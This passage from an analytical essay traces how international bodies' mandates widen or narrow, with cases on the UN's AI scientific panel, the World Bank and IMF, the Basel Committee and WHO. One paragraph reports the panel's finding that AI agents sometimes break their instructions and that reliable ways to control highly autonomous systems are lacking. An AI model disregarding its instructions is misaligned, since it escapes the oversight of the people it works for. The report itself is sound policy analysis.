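The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. But when Guterres submitted his 40 names in February 2026, the American representative requested a recorded vote and called the panel and dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said its concern was a Russian nominee with links to Russian state institutions.

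The AP reported that American allies, unlike the United States, voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement that Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel also supported.

The United States made three arguments against the panel, some stronger than others. One was that the UN should not "regulate or stifle" AI. This is hard to apply to a panel that reviews published research and cannot tell governments what to do, but it makes more sense as a warning about what the dialogue might become. Another was that the UN would cede influence to authoritarian governments. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said, in an AP story carried by Newsday, that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that such governments might influence. But the resolution gives the panel no authority over any country's AI, and the panel's members serve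 as individuals.

The complaint about transparency has more substance. Lovelace objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Guterres said they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. The resolution required an open call, published criteria and disclosure of conflicts of interest. But negotiators had dropped the independent appointment committee, a change that Global Partners Digital also criticised. The Assembly then voted on the whole list at once, so a state that objected to one person had to accept that person or oppose everyone.

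The American representative also urged the UN to concentrate on its "core missions", including peace and security. Yet in November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions on military AI in the Assembly's disarmament committee (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The United States also stayed away from a UN exchange on military AI in June 2026 (Arms Control Association, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). This suggests that the United States' objection to UN work on AI extends beyond the civilian subjects it called overreach.

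### The first report and the first dialogue

At the panel's first meeting, its members heard that their mandate was "intentionally broad". Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, told them that it ran from the most advanced systems to effects already visible in societies and economies. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their appointment. It has seven parts, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists:

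- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Despite this breadth, the panel addressed severe risks. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they already break them in some cases. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are also lacking. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and leads the International AI Safety Report, warned that scientists could not rule out "catastrophic harm" from more capable AI.

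The panel also examined who controls AI and how governments oversee it. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines but found that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

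Although the panel is barred from giving prescriptive advice, it concluded that AI needs stronger independent evaluation and common standards, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. This is close to a recommendation, but it doesn't specify who should do the evaluating or what should happen if a model does badly. A first full assessment is due in 2027.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. It was the first meeting on AI governance for all UN members, as the EU noted in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, and it gave a voice to many countries outside the G7 and the network of institutes. The resolution required only a summary by the co-chairs, so governments did not have to agree on anything. Attendance was also a concern, as the G77 had said in April,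 because developing countries depend on voluntary funding for travel.

### Why this is not drift

Global Partners Digital called the June 2025 draft a "clear regression", and it was one compared with the May draft. However, the missing functions are gaps in the founding remit rather than mandate drift, because drift is measured against the resolution. In its first months, the panel did the work set out in the resolution.

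The distinction affects how critics can seek a missing function. The panel's remit does not mention early warnings, so critics who want them must persuade governments to add them or persuade the panel to use the freedom it has. If the remit had required early warnings and the panel had stopped issuing them, critics could cite the text and ask it to resume. The EU has tried persuading the panel. In EEAS's *EU Statement*, it asked how the panel could provide rapid assessments between annual reports and suggested thematic briefs on nine subjects, including cybersecurity and malicious use. Regular briefs would provide much of the early-warning function without changing the resolution.

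The panel's working mandate could also shift in other directions. China wants capacity building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. The panel has no guaranteed budget beyond existing UN resources, so it may have to choose between nine briefs for the EU and deeper work on the needs of developing countries, and donors could influence the choice. Drift would be visible if several annual reports in a row omitted either risks or opportunities while the resolution still required both.

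Control by principals explains the original limits well, because the member states wrote them. Depoliticisation explains part of the pattern, because states that disagreed about what the dialogue should decide could still agree to a non-prescriptive scientific report. But the advisers had proposed a scientific panel from the start, so it was more than a substitute for the functions that states rejected. The same states can soon change the remit, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, about a year and a half before the first panel members' terms end.

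## The World Bank, the IMF and studies of many organisations

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are strong evidence against the idea that broad bodies narrow as they age. Governments founded both in 1944 with fairly specific jobs, and both lost much of their original work within 30 years. They survived by broadening their work. The Bank moved from rebuilding Europe to fighting poverty and climate change, and the IMF moved from exchange rates to the details of its borrowers' laws. Since 2025 the US government has pushed both to drop some of these subjects but has also asked for new ones.

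### From rebuilding Europe to fighting poverty

The Bank made its first loan, of $250 million, to France in 1947. American aid under the Marshall Plan soon funded most of the reconstruction, and the Bank turned to financing dams, roads and power stations in poorer countries. Robert McNamara, its president from 1968 to 1981, made poverty a central concern. James Wolfensohn, who became president in 1995, gave more attention to good governance and the environment. The Bank later adopted two successive plans on climate change.

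Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, made the best-known case against its expanding mandate in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001). She argued that the Bank had embraced "an unachievable vision" of conquering poverty instead of a mission it could carry out, and that it had become too complex to manage. A 2002 press article, republished by Global Policy Forum, quotes her call for a return to basics. It adds that the Bank's work overlapped with that of UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and that William Easterly, a former adviser in the Bank's research department, shared her concern.

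Some critics doubted that the Bank had changed as much as Einhorn thought. Multinational Monitor's *Programmed to Fail* described Wolfensohn's agenda as an attempt to recast the Bank's image, and accused the Bank of clinging to a bankrupt model of development. If that is right, the Bank's stated aims widened much more than its working mandate. Opinion on Wolfensohn was also divided. Prospect's *James Wolfensohn* recalls that the *Financial Times* welcomed him as a "renaissance man" in 1995 and, six years later, ran a profile blaming him for the Bank's decline.

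Einhorn also changed her view of what the basics were. According to IDEAs, a network of development economists, she proposed in 2006 to wind up the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the original part of the World Bank. She wanted to end lending to middle-income countries, which can borrow from private investors, and concentrate on poorer ones. This would have narrowed the Bank considerably but not returned it to its founders' design.

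### How the IMF outlived its first task

The IMF's founders wanted to prevent a repeat of the 1930s, when countries tried to revive their economies by exporting at one another's expense. Each member had to declare a fixed exchange rate, called a par value, and could change it only with international agreement. The Fund would lend to members that ran short of foreign currency, so they would not have to shrink their economies to maintain the rate. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004) points out that the 1944 treaty had no provision for attaching conditions to these loans.

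The United States blocked IMF loans until the Fund agreed to demand guarantees from borrowers, and in 1950 members drew nothing. During the 1950s the staff worked out a standard set of loan conditions that limited budget deficits and credit. Members did not write conditional lending into the Fund's founding treaty until 1969, so one of its main activities had no explicit basis there for more than a decade.

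The system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, and the IMF lost its job of maintaining it. The Fund was also losing borrowers, because many developing countries could now borrow from private banks without accepting its conditions. It softened some conditions to attract borrowers. Then in 1982 a wave of countries came close to default. The Fund gained a new role by keeping governments paying their debts and requiring the banks to make new loans.

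Babb and Buira sort the conditions into three groups. Each new group joined the earlier ones without replacing them:

| Began in | What borrowers had to do | Main cause, according to Babb and Buira |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Limit budget deficits and credit | A young organisation looking for a role the United States would support |
| 1970s | Keep up payments to private creditors | Interests the Fund shared with the banks |
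| 1980s | Make structural reforms, such as privatisation and freer trade, and later fight corruption and money laundering | Pressure from the US Treasury |

Peru's agreements with the Fund illustrate the growth. The first, in 1954, was two pages long and had no explicit targets. The 1963 agreement was six pages long and set fiscal and monetary limits. By 1993 the agreement had grown to 13 pages and covered trade, privatisation and the deregulation of labour law.

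### Creep or push

Babb and Buira accept that staff-led mission creep explains part of the early history, but they attribute the structural reforms to "mission push" by the US Treasury.

Their evidence starts with timing. In 1985 the US Treasury secretary, James Baker, called on the Fund and the Bank to help liberalise markets in developing countries, and the Fund supported his initiative. In the 1990s the Treasury under Robert Rubin pressed the Fund to amend its treaty so that it could make borrowers remove capital controls, which its founders had encouraged. Some later conditions, such as those on terrorist financing, suited American policy but had little to do with the Fund's economic expertise. The Fund also kept promoting free-market reforms after many academic economists had begun to doubt them.

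However, Babb and Buira acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial, since the Fund's internal discussions were not public. Two other changes may have contributed. The Fund's resources fell from 14% of world imports in 1970 to under 3% in 2004, which gave it a reason to ration loans through stricter terms, and economists had come to favour markets more. Buira worked for the secretariat of the G24, which represents developing countries at the Fund and the Bank, so he had an interest in the dispute.

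One detail in their own paper suggests creep. During the 1980s the Fund's staff brought numerous proposals for structural conditions to the executive board, which represents the members. Resistance was fierce at first, particularly from developing countries, but later weakened. This looks like bureaucratic expansion, but the staff were divided. Joseph Gold, the long-time head of the legal department, argued that neither logic nor law gave the Fund jurisdiction over economic growth. Most likely, the Treasury created the opportunity and some of the staff were keen to take it.

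The Fund's staff certainly gained power. The Fund can check every quarter whether a government has kept its deficit below a limit, but it is hard to measure a government's progress towards privatising its railways. The staff therefore relied more on their own judgement, and on steps that a government had to take before it received any money. The average number of these steps per loan rose from less than one in the late 1980s to more than five a decade later, and Ukraine's 1997 loan had 45.

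Only the beginning of this history fits the multitask problem. The first conditions suited a young organisation partly because they were easy to measure, as the theory would predict. But the Fund also took on structural reforms, which were much harder to measure. When a powerful principal wants a task done, it may not matter much that the results are hard to measure.

### What the number of conditions shows

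The largest count of the Fund's conditions comes from Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016), in *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*. They searched 4,590 loan documents and found 55,465 conditions in 131 countries. Multiplying their average for each year by the number of programmes gives a rough total:

| Year | Active programmes | Average conditions per programme | Approximate total |
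|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 36 | 20.9 | 750 |
| 1995 | 67 | 36.3 | 2,430 |
| 2003 | 57 | 45.3 | 2,580 |
| 2008 | 46 | 30.4 | 1,400 |
| 2014 | 35 | 38.7 | 1,350 |

The average IMF programme had 85% more conditions in 2014 than in 1985. But the total number of conditions across all programmes fell by almost half between 2003 and 2014, mainly because fewer countries were borrowing.

After criticism of its loans in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the Fund promised to streamline its loan conditions. One of those loans, to Indonesia, had 140 structural conditions at its peak. In 2014 Christine Lagarde, then the Fund's managing director, said of structural adjustment, "We don't do that any more." Kentikelenis and colleagues found that the average programme's structural conditions fell from about 16 a year at the end of the 1990s to about 12 in 2014, but the 2014 figure was the same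 as the average for 2001–07.

About 87% of the conditions fall in the four areas that the researchers class as the Fund's core: debt, the financial sector and monetary policy, public finances, and trade and exchange rates. The other 13% concern state-owned companies, labour, institutions or poverty. On these figures, the Fund added many subjects, but most of its conditions stayed close to its old work.

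But the 87% figure probably understates the widening. A debt limit that applies every quarter can count four times in a year, while an order to sell the state telephone company counts once. The core areas also include freer trade, which Babb and Buira place among the structural reforms of the 1980s. And Kentikelenis and colleagues warn that a count gives a minor audit the same weight as a new tax.

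Conditions on poverty show how far a formal task can differ from practice. Fewer than 10% of programmes had such a condition before 1997, and about 70% did from 2012. Most of these conditions set a minimum for spending on health, education and other social services. In sub-Saharan Africa, the researchers could trace the results of 362 such minimums, of which governments had met 184, or 51%. Missing a social target rarely put a loan at risk, and in 12 of the 18 worst cases, the government met every budget target on record while missing most or all of its social ones.

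Kentikelenis and colleagues call this hypocrisy, meaning that the Fund adopted the language of its critics without changing its priorities much. Some governments may have lacked the capacity or the will to spend more. Either way, it would be largely wrong to conclude from a count of the subjects in loan agreements that the Fund had become an anti-poverty organisation.

A subject can also disappear because the work is finished. Loan conditions on state-owned companies became less common after the 1990s, mostly among repeat borrowers that had already sold or reformed many of these companies. New borrowers still faced such conditions.

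### The American demand of 2025

On 23 April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the World Bank and the IMF to return to their founding missions. *Reforms needed at IMF and World Bank, US Treasury Secretary says* (Fitzgerald, 2025) reported that he accused the IMF of mission creep into climate, gender and social issues, which he said were crowding out its economic work. *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (Axios, 2025) reported that he would use American power to push both institutions in a new direction. He ruled out leaving either one.

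The IMF responded within months. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported a plan to merge the Fund's climate division and gender unit into a new division for "macro-financial and structural policies" (do Rosario, *IMF to revamp key unit as U.S. objects to climate, gender stance*). The report relied on unnamed sources, but in October 2026 the Treasury publicly welcomed the consolidation and the removal of some issues from the Fund's work programme. Bessent's former chief of staff, Daniel Katz, had meanwhile become the Fund's second most senior official. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* says member countries reportedly felt pressure to avoid discussing climate.

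The United States has about 16% of the votes at the IMF, and major decisions need 85%, so it can block these decisions but cannot make them alone. The Fund's managers, however, could merge two divisions without a vote by the members as a whole, and they had good reason to keep their largest shareholder happy. The change was therefore imposed in substance.

The change may also have been smaller than it sounds. Kristalina Georgieva, the Fund's managing director, had said earlier in 2025 that the Fund had no climate experts and that this was "not our job". The Biden administration had doubts about the Fund's climate work as well. The Fund also kept its Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which had lent to more than 20 countries for purposes including addressing climate change and preparing for pandemics. Bessent was still complaining about the trust's lending in October 2026.

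The American demands would add subjects to the World Bank's work as well as remove some. In April 2026, Bessent welcomed the approaching end of the Bank's climate plan and asked it to finance critical minerals, for which the United States wants to depend less on China (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). He also praised the Bank's return to nuclear energy after decades away (Channels TV, 2026, *US Treasury Chief Backs IMF, World Bank After Criticism*). In October he called on it to lift its ban on financing oil and gas production.

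The Bank has changed its priorities, but it has hardly returned to a short list of basics. Down To Earth's *WB-IMF Spring meetings* (2026) describes a turn from climate towards jobs, productivity and private investment. The Bank's plans include helping 300 million farmers, connecting 300 million Africans to electricity, and working with other lenders to secure water for a billion people.

Bessent has a better historical case at the IMF. In a written statement reported in IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, he asked the Fund to examine how governments use exchange rates and other policies to gain an advantage in trade. That is close to what its founders had in mind. But the Center for Global Development's *For the Bretton Woods Institutions, “Staying True” Cannot Mean Standing Still* answered his speech by pointing out that the world has changed since 1944.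 If the Fund had kept strictly to its founding tasks, it would have had much less to do after 1973.

Control by principals explains these changes well. This explanation can be tested further if a future American government wants work on climate again. If the Fund then restores the old units, its managers were following Washington in 2025. Otherwise, they may have been glad of a reason to drop the subject.

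### Studies of many organisations

The Bank and the Fund are unusually rich and powerful, so their history may be a poor guide to other bodies. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) tracked which of 25 policy areas each of 76 international organisations covered between 1950 and 2010. Organisations set up for general purposes by members with a sense of community, such as the European Union, tended to add areas. Those set up for a specific task changed much less, and neither group usually narrowed its coverage.

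This is the best evidence against a general tendency to narrow, but a count of policy areas can miss large changes. Suppose an organisation spends a tenth of its budget on each of ten areas, and twenty years later spends 91% on one and 1% on each of the others. It still covers ten areas, although most of its staff now work on one. A count can also miss widening, as when the IMF's conditions grew far more detailed within public finance, which was always one of its areas.

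Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked at whether international economic organisations, most of them regional, were doing anything useful. She found that only about half were fully functioning. Almost four in ten were "zombies", which still held meetings and employed staff but made little progress towards their goals. The rest existed only in name. A zombie can keep every subject in its founding treaty, so a count of policy areas would show no change. Gray's categories require more judgement than such a count, and results for regional trade bodies may not hold for organisations working on health or security.

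Other organisations close altogether. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. A study that looks mainly at survivors can therefore get the wrong answer. For example, 50 of 100 broad bodies might widen and the other 50 narrow. If members then close 10 of those that widened and 30 of those that narrowed, two thirds of the remaining 60 will have widened. A researcher who studied only these 60 would wrongly conclude that broad bodies tend to widen.

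The bias could also be in the opposite direction if overstretched bodies are more likely to fail. To find out, a researcher would need to know what each organisation was working on in the years before it closed, but old budgets and staff lists are harder to find than treaties.

This research does not fit the AI bodies well, since neither a national institute nor a summit series is an international organisation of the kind studied. The general-purpose organisations whose mandates widened most had members who wanted to do more together. Members of the network of AI institutes struggle to agree on what a test result means, so there is less reason to expect the network's mandate to widen in the same way.

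### Tasks that pile up at the United Nations

An organisation's formal tasks can keep growing even when its funding does not. In March 2025 António Guterres launched UN80, a reform programme named after the UN's 80th anniversary. It included a review of the UN's mandates, defined as any requests that member states make in resolutions or decisions. The review, published that summer, counted more than 40,000 resolutions and decisions since 1946. In 2024 the UN supported 27,000 meetings of 240 bodies, and its Secretariat produced 1,100 reports, a fifth more than in 1990.

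Meanwhile, the General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget to $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than for 2025, and the UN often has less than the approved amount to spend because members pay their dues late. A government can request a new report just by getting a sentence into a resolution, but removing an old request requires the agreement of other governments, some of which may have fought for it.

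The Secretary-General cannot cancel these requests himself. An office with ten reports to write and enough staff for seven must either neglect three or write all ten badly. If it neglects the same three every year, its working mandate narrows even though member states have not shortened its list of tasks.

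## The Basel Committee: from early warning to capital standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the closest older parallel to the network of AI institutes, because it is a technical forum that settled on standards. Central bank governors founded it in 1974 and asked it to consider an early warning system for banking crises. Its members decided against one, and in 1988 they agreed on how much capital banks should hold. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, they added rules for several risks that the capital standard had missed.

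### A small failure with wide effects

On 26 June 1974, West German supervisors withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily in foreign exchange trading. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche Marks and were waiting for dollars in New York. Because of the time difference, Herstatt closed before paying them. It was only the country's 35th biggest bank, but according to Bank Underground's *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (2015), banks in several countries began to delay payments to one another, which threatened the international payment system.

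Supervisors were badly prepared for this. Banks had spent a decade expanding abroad and borrowing from one another, while supervisors still worked within national borders. Peter Cooke, who later chaired the committee, recalled in the Bank of England's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities* (1981) how little contact supervisors in different countries had had. There were some foreign branches and subsidiaries that no supervisor considered its responsibility.

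That December, the governors from the Group of Ten (G10) leading industrial countries decided to set up a committee at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, with two experts from each country, one in supervision and one in foreign exchange. They asked it to give "particular attention to the need for an early warning system". This was the only specific task they set, as Goodhart (2011) points out in *External and foreign exchange issues*, a chapter of his history of the committee.

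The first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, took a broader view of the mandate. According to *Liquidity* (2011), another chapter of Goodhart's history, Blunden told the first meeting that the main objective was to help ensure banks were solvent and liquid. A bank is solvent if it owns more than it owes, and liquid if it can find the cash to make its payments on time.

### Why members would not build a warning system

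Under a full early warning system, one international body would have collected reports on all international banking and looked for danger spots. The committee discussed early warning at all five of its meetings in 1975, but Goodhart writes that members soon found they were unwilling to act on it.

Blunden (1977), in *International co-operation in banking supervision*, argued that the system would have duplicated much of what national supervisors already did and conflicted with the law in many countries. Some supervisors could not show a foreign colleague a bank's confidential returns even when both wanted the exchange. Blunden also thought that governments would not put their banks under an international authority, because supervision was a "jealously guarded national prerogative".

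Sharing a suspicion can also be dangerous. Suppose a supervisor in Frankfurt suspects a German bank of hiding losses and tells colleagues in eleven other countries. If one of them warns banks at home, those banks may stop lending to the German bank, which could then fail even if the suspicion was wrong.

Members chose to exchange such information informally. Blunden argued that supervisors would pass on unconfirmed reports more readily to people they knew well and trusted to treat the reports as unconfirmed. The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past* describes the result as "an informal sharing of gossip". The arrangement had some value. When a small group of banks centred on the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud collapsed in 1976, supervisors in four countries handled the collapse with little effect on markets, and Blunden credited the relationships they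 had formed in Basel. However, he was judging his own committee, and the case was small.

The experts chose this narrowing, but it did not clearly break their instructions. The governors had asked them to consider the need for a warning system, so the experts could legitimately conclude that an international one was impractical.

### Deciding who supervises what

The committee made faster progress on who should supervise a bank's offices abroad, a question members could settle without discussing particular banks. They agreed on guidelines, later called the Concordat, which the governors endorsed in December 1975.

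The division of work depended on the type of office and the type of risk. A foreign branch is legally part of its parent bank, so the parent country's supervisor would lead on its solvency. A subsidiary is a separate company, so the host country's supervisor would lead, while the parent's supervisor considered what the parent might have to pay if the subsidiary got into trouble. Host supervisors would look after liquidity in both cases, because they knew the local markets. The main aim was to leave no foreign bank unsupervised.

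The Concordat did not decide who would rescue a failing bank. Cooke acknowledged in 1981 that countries had not fully implemented its guidelines and that secrecy laws were still an obstacle. In 1978 the committee recommended that supervisors assess a bank's worldwide business as a whole, so that the bank could not take excessive risks through a subsidiary in a country with lax rules.

At this stage members compared methods, agreed on broad principles and left the details to each country. They did not want to harmonise national rules. Setting a common numerical standard would be a new function for the committee, even though it meant concentrating on fewer subjects.

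### From principles to a number

In 1982 several Latin American countries could not repay their debts, which revealed that many international banks had too little capital to absorb large losses. Two years later, at the initiative of Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, the governors gave the committee a new mandate to bring national capital rules closer together. They also let Cooke make recommendations that some members did not support. Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, found that Japan, France and Germany opposed the project. The governors nevertheless approved the Basel Capital Accord in July 1988.

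A capital ratio compares a bank's own funds, which absorb losses before depositors lose money, with its loans and other assets. The Accord gave riskier assets more weight and set a minimum ratio of 8%, so a bank with $100 million of loans at full weight needed $8 million of capital. Supervisors could agree on a capital rule more easily than on a liquidity rule because they could build on methods they already used at home, whereas liquidity also depended on several currencies and on which central bank would lend in an emergency.

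The Accord also had a commercial motive. If one country demanded more capital than another, its banks could lose business to foreign rivals. A common minimum reduced this problem, and BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* lists doing so among the Accord's purposes.

The Accord spread far beyond the G10 to virtually every country with active international banks, although the committee could not compel any of them to introduce it. Sato (2024), in *Overview of the History of Banking Supervision*, calls the committee's rules "soft law", which works through peer pressure because the committee cannot punish a country that ignores them. The committee had prepared for the Accord's wider adoption by inviting supervisors from about 80 countries to a conference in London in 1979 and holding further conferences about every two years. In early 1988, a Dutch member hoped to use the next one, in Tokyo,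 to win wider support for the capital rules.

Countries that adopted the standard did not necessarily apply it properly. In 1993 the committee confirmed that G10 banks with substantial international business met the minimum, but it did not begin systematic peer reviews of members' rules until 2012.

### What the capital standard missed

The committee had worked on liquidity long before the crisis of 2007–08. According to *Global liquidity regulation* (Bonner and Hilbers, 2015), a subgroup recommended a common minimum standard in February 1985. The subgroup later added the idea of a "survival time", which is how long a bank could withstand stress without help from its central bank. The committee did not take up the recommendation.

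A second subgroup then outlined a test that compared the securities a bank could easily sell with the cash it might lose over one month and over three months. The committee never discussed this proposal in detail. The subgroup came to oppose a common standard, and the committee dissolved it in 1992. Guidelines on managing liquidity followed, but they set no minimum.

Bonner and Hilbers, who worked at the Dutch central bank, identify three obstacles. No liquidity crisis had put supervisors under pressure to act. Some members thought capital rules would also address liquidity. They reasoned that well-capitalised banks could always borrow and that the rules favoured safer assets, which were usually easier to sell. Central banks also accepted different assets as security for their loans, so they could not easily agree on which assets counted as liquid.

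The second of these beliefs looks doubtful in the light of what banks did after 1988. Bonner and Hilbers compared banks in four countries:

| Country | Change in capital ratio, 1988–93 | Change in liquidity ratio, 1988–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +10% | −48% |
| Italy | +30% | −41% |
| Spain | +7% | −70% |
| United States | +50% | −7% (to 1992) |

One possible reason is that capital and liquid assets are both expensive to hold, so banks that had to raise more capital saved money by holding less cash. Banks would then have been neglecting the risk that their supervisors did not measure, as in the multitask problem. But the liquidity figures cover only cash and central bank reserves, and American banks raised their capital most while cutting liquidity least. Dutch banks' liquidity had also been falling for decades before the Accord. The fall in liquidity may therefore have been a side effect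 of the capital rules, but the evidence does not prove it.

Before the 2007–08 crisis, many banks paid for long-term assets with short-term borrowing. When investors began to doubt securities backed by American mortgages, this funding became unavailable, even to some banks with enough capital. Banks then had to sell assets at the same time, which drove down prices and weakened other banks that held similar assets. A rule based on each bank's own balance sheet could not capture this danger. In 2005, a joint group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors had noticed that most firms' liquidity measures did not account for market-wide shocks.

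Besides the committee's narrow focus, the capital rules themselves had weaknesses. Banks could lower their capital requirement by moving loans into separate companies that did not appear on their balance sheets. From the end of 1997, they could also use their own models to calculate part of that requirement. During the crisis, many investors stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported. The committee's own studies found worrying differences in how banks calculated them.

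### Wider again after the crisis

In 2010 the committee agreed on a new set of standards, called Basel III, which G20 leaders had endorsed the month before. Basel Committee (2011) explains that strong capital requirements are necessary for a stable banking sector but "not sufficient". The main additions addressed weaknesses that the crisis had exposed:

| Weakness | New rule |
|---|---|
| Banks could run out of cash within days | Enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress |
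| Banks relied on short-term funding for long-term assets | A minimum level of stable funding |
| Risk weights could make a heavily indebted bank look safe | A minimum of capital against all assets, whatever their risk |
| Many banks lent too much during the same boom | A capital buffer that supervisors can raise in a boom |
| The failure of a very large bank could damage the whole system | Extra capital for the most important banks |

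The 30-day rule resembles the test that the subgroup had outlined some twenty years earlier. The committee's narrowing was therefore reversible, partly because its experts had already done some of the technical work. Bureaucratic expansion is a poor explanation for this widening, because a committee that mainly wanted more to do would have welcomed the liquidity proposals of the 1980s.

Control by principals fits better, because the governors set the mandates of 1974 and 1984, and political leaders backed the reforms of 2010. But each of these decisions followed a crisis, and the committee has usually prepared for the kind of crisis it has just seen. The liquidity rules did not settle how to supervise liquidity. After Silicon Valley Bank and several other banks failed or needed rescue in 2023, the committee wrote that liquidity supervision "may need to evolve".

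### What carries over to AI testers

AI institutes face a similar problem with secrecy, because companies show them unreleased models in confidence. The Basel experience suggests that staff who know one another may share warnings they would not send to a central register. But these contacts are fragile, because they depend on particular people and on governments that let them talk.

The network could also divide testing among its members, as the Concordat divided the supervision of international banks. Members might agree, for example, that the institute in a developer's home country tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, while other institutes test its safeguards in their own languages. Each institute would need to know what the others had tested, but not every detail of their results.

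The Basel Committee set its first numerical standard 13 years after its first meeting, so the network's guidance documents, which cover only methods, may be an early stage of its work. But AI testers have a harder measurement problem. More capital makes a bank safer, other things being equal, because capital absorbs losses. A model's score on a set of questions is much less directly linked to the harm the model might cause.

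The Basel Committee also differs from the AI institutes in who directs it. The G10 governors met regularly and could jointly give their experts a new task, as they did in 1984 despite opposition from three countries. The AI institutes answer to separate governments, and no comparable group above them can settle a disagreement.

The most important difference is legal power. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and its Membership* (2001) records that each country sends its central bank and the authority formally responsible for supervising banks. These officials could apply at home what they had agreed in Basel, although some changes needed new laws. Blunden told members in 1975 that they could legitimately use the committee's decisions to strengthen their position with their own banks. An AI institute can use the network's guidance in the same way, but developers can usually refuse to follow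 it because most institutes have no power to make them comply.

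## The World Health Organization: a broad constitution and earmarked money

The World Health Organization (WHO) still has the broad aims its founders agreed on in 1946, but its members as a group no longer control most of its spending. They froze their dues in the 1980s, and donors gave more and more money for purposes they chose themselves. By 2008–09, about half of WHO's budget went to infectious diseases, compared with only a quarter of the members' dues. No government ordered this shift, which makes WHO the clearest case of gradual change among the older organisations.

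### Wide aims and frozen dues

WHO's constitution took effect in April 1948. It defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", as ITU's *World Health Organization* records. According to WHO's *Constitution*, the organization's objective is "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". Article 2 makes WHO the directing and coordinating authority on international health work, and gives it the tasks of helping governments strengthen their health services and providing aid in emergencies. Amendments came into force in 1977, 1984, 1994 and 2005, but the objective has not changed. Because the constitution can justify work on almost any cause of ill health, WHO's actual priorities depend on its budget.

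Members pay assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues based mainly on a country's wealth. For 2022–23 the United States owed $219.3 million and Belize owed $9,970. WHO can spend this money on anything in the programme that members approve at the World Health Assembly. The rest of its income is mostly voluntary. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO*, describe three main kinds of voluntary contribution:

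- core contributions, which WHO can use for any part of its programme
- thematic contributions, which support a broad subject such as universal health coverage
- specified contributions, which WHO must spend on a programme or project the donor has named

Specified contributions are the strictest form of earmarking, and they made up 87% of voluntary contributions in 2022–23, according to WHO.

In the early 1980s the Assembly stopped raising dues except to match inflation, and in 1993 it ended the inflation adjustment as well. The table combines figures from Iwunna and colleagues, Sridhar and Woods's *Trojan Multilateralism* (2013), and the University of York's *The World Health Organisation*. These sources calculate the share in slightly different ways.

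| Period | Dues as a share of WHO's budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | About 75% | Iwunna and colleagues |
| 1998–99 | 47% or 51% | University of York; Sridhar and Woods |
| 2008–09 | 23% | Sridhar and Woods |
| 2010–11 | 25% | Iwunna and colleagues |
| 2018–19 | 16% | University of York |
| 2020–21 | 12% | Iwunna and colleagues |

Dues fell as a share of the budget mainly because voluntary contributions grew. According to Sridhar and Woods, dues rose from about $840 million in 1998–99 to $960 million in 2008–09, less than inflation, while the whole budget grew from $1.6 billion to $4.2 billion. The last figure in the table exaggerates the trend, because donors gave about $2.2 billion more than the approved budget during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dues would have been about 16% of the approved budget.

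### What donors chose to fund

Sridhar and Woods call funding "Trojan multilateralism" when it looks like support for an international organisation but brings the donor's own goals into it. They link the practice to the success of newer bodies such as the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi, which pays for vaccines. These bodies have narrow goals, measurable results and short donor commitments. Sridhar and Woods argue that donors have brought the same features into WHO through earmarking.

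Their best evidence is a comparison of how WHO spent its two kinds of money in 2008–09. The dollar amounts and the last column below follow from their percentages:

| Subject | Share of dues | Share of voluntary money | Share of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 25% ($240 million) | 60% ($1,960 million) | 52% |
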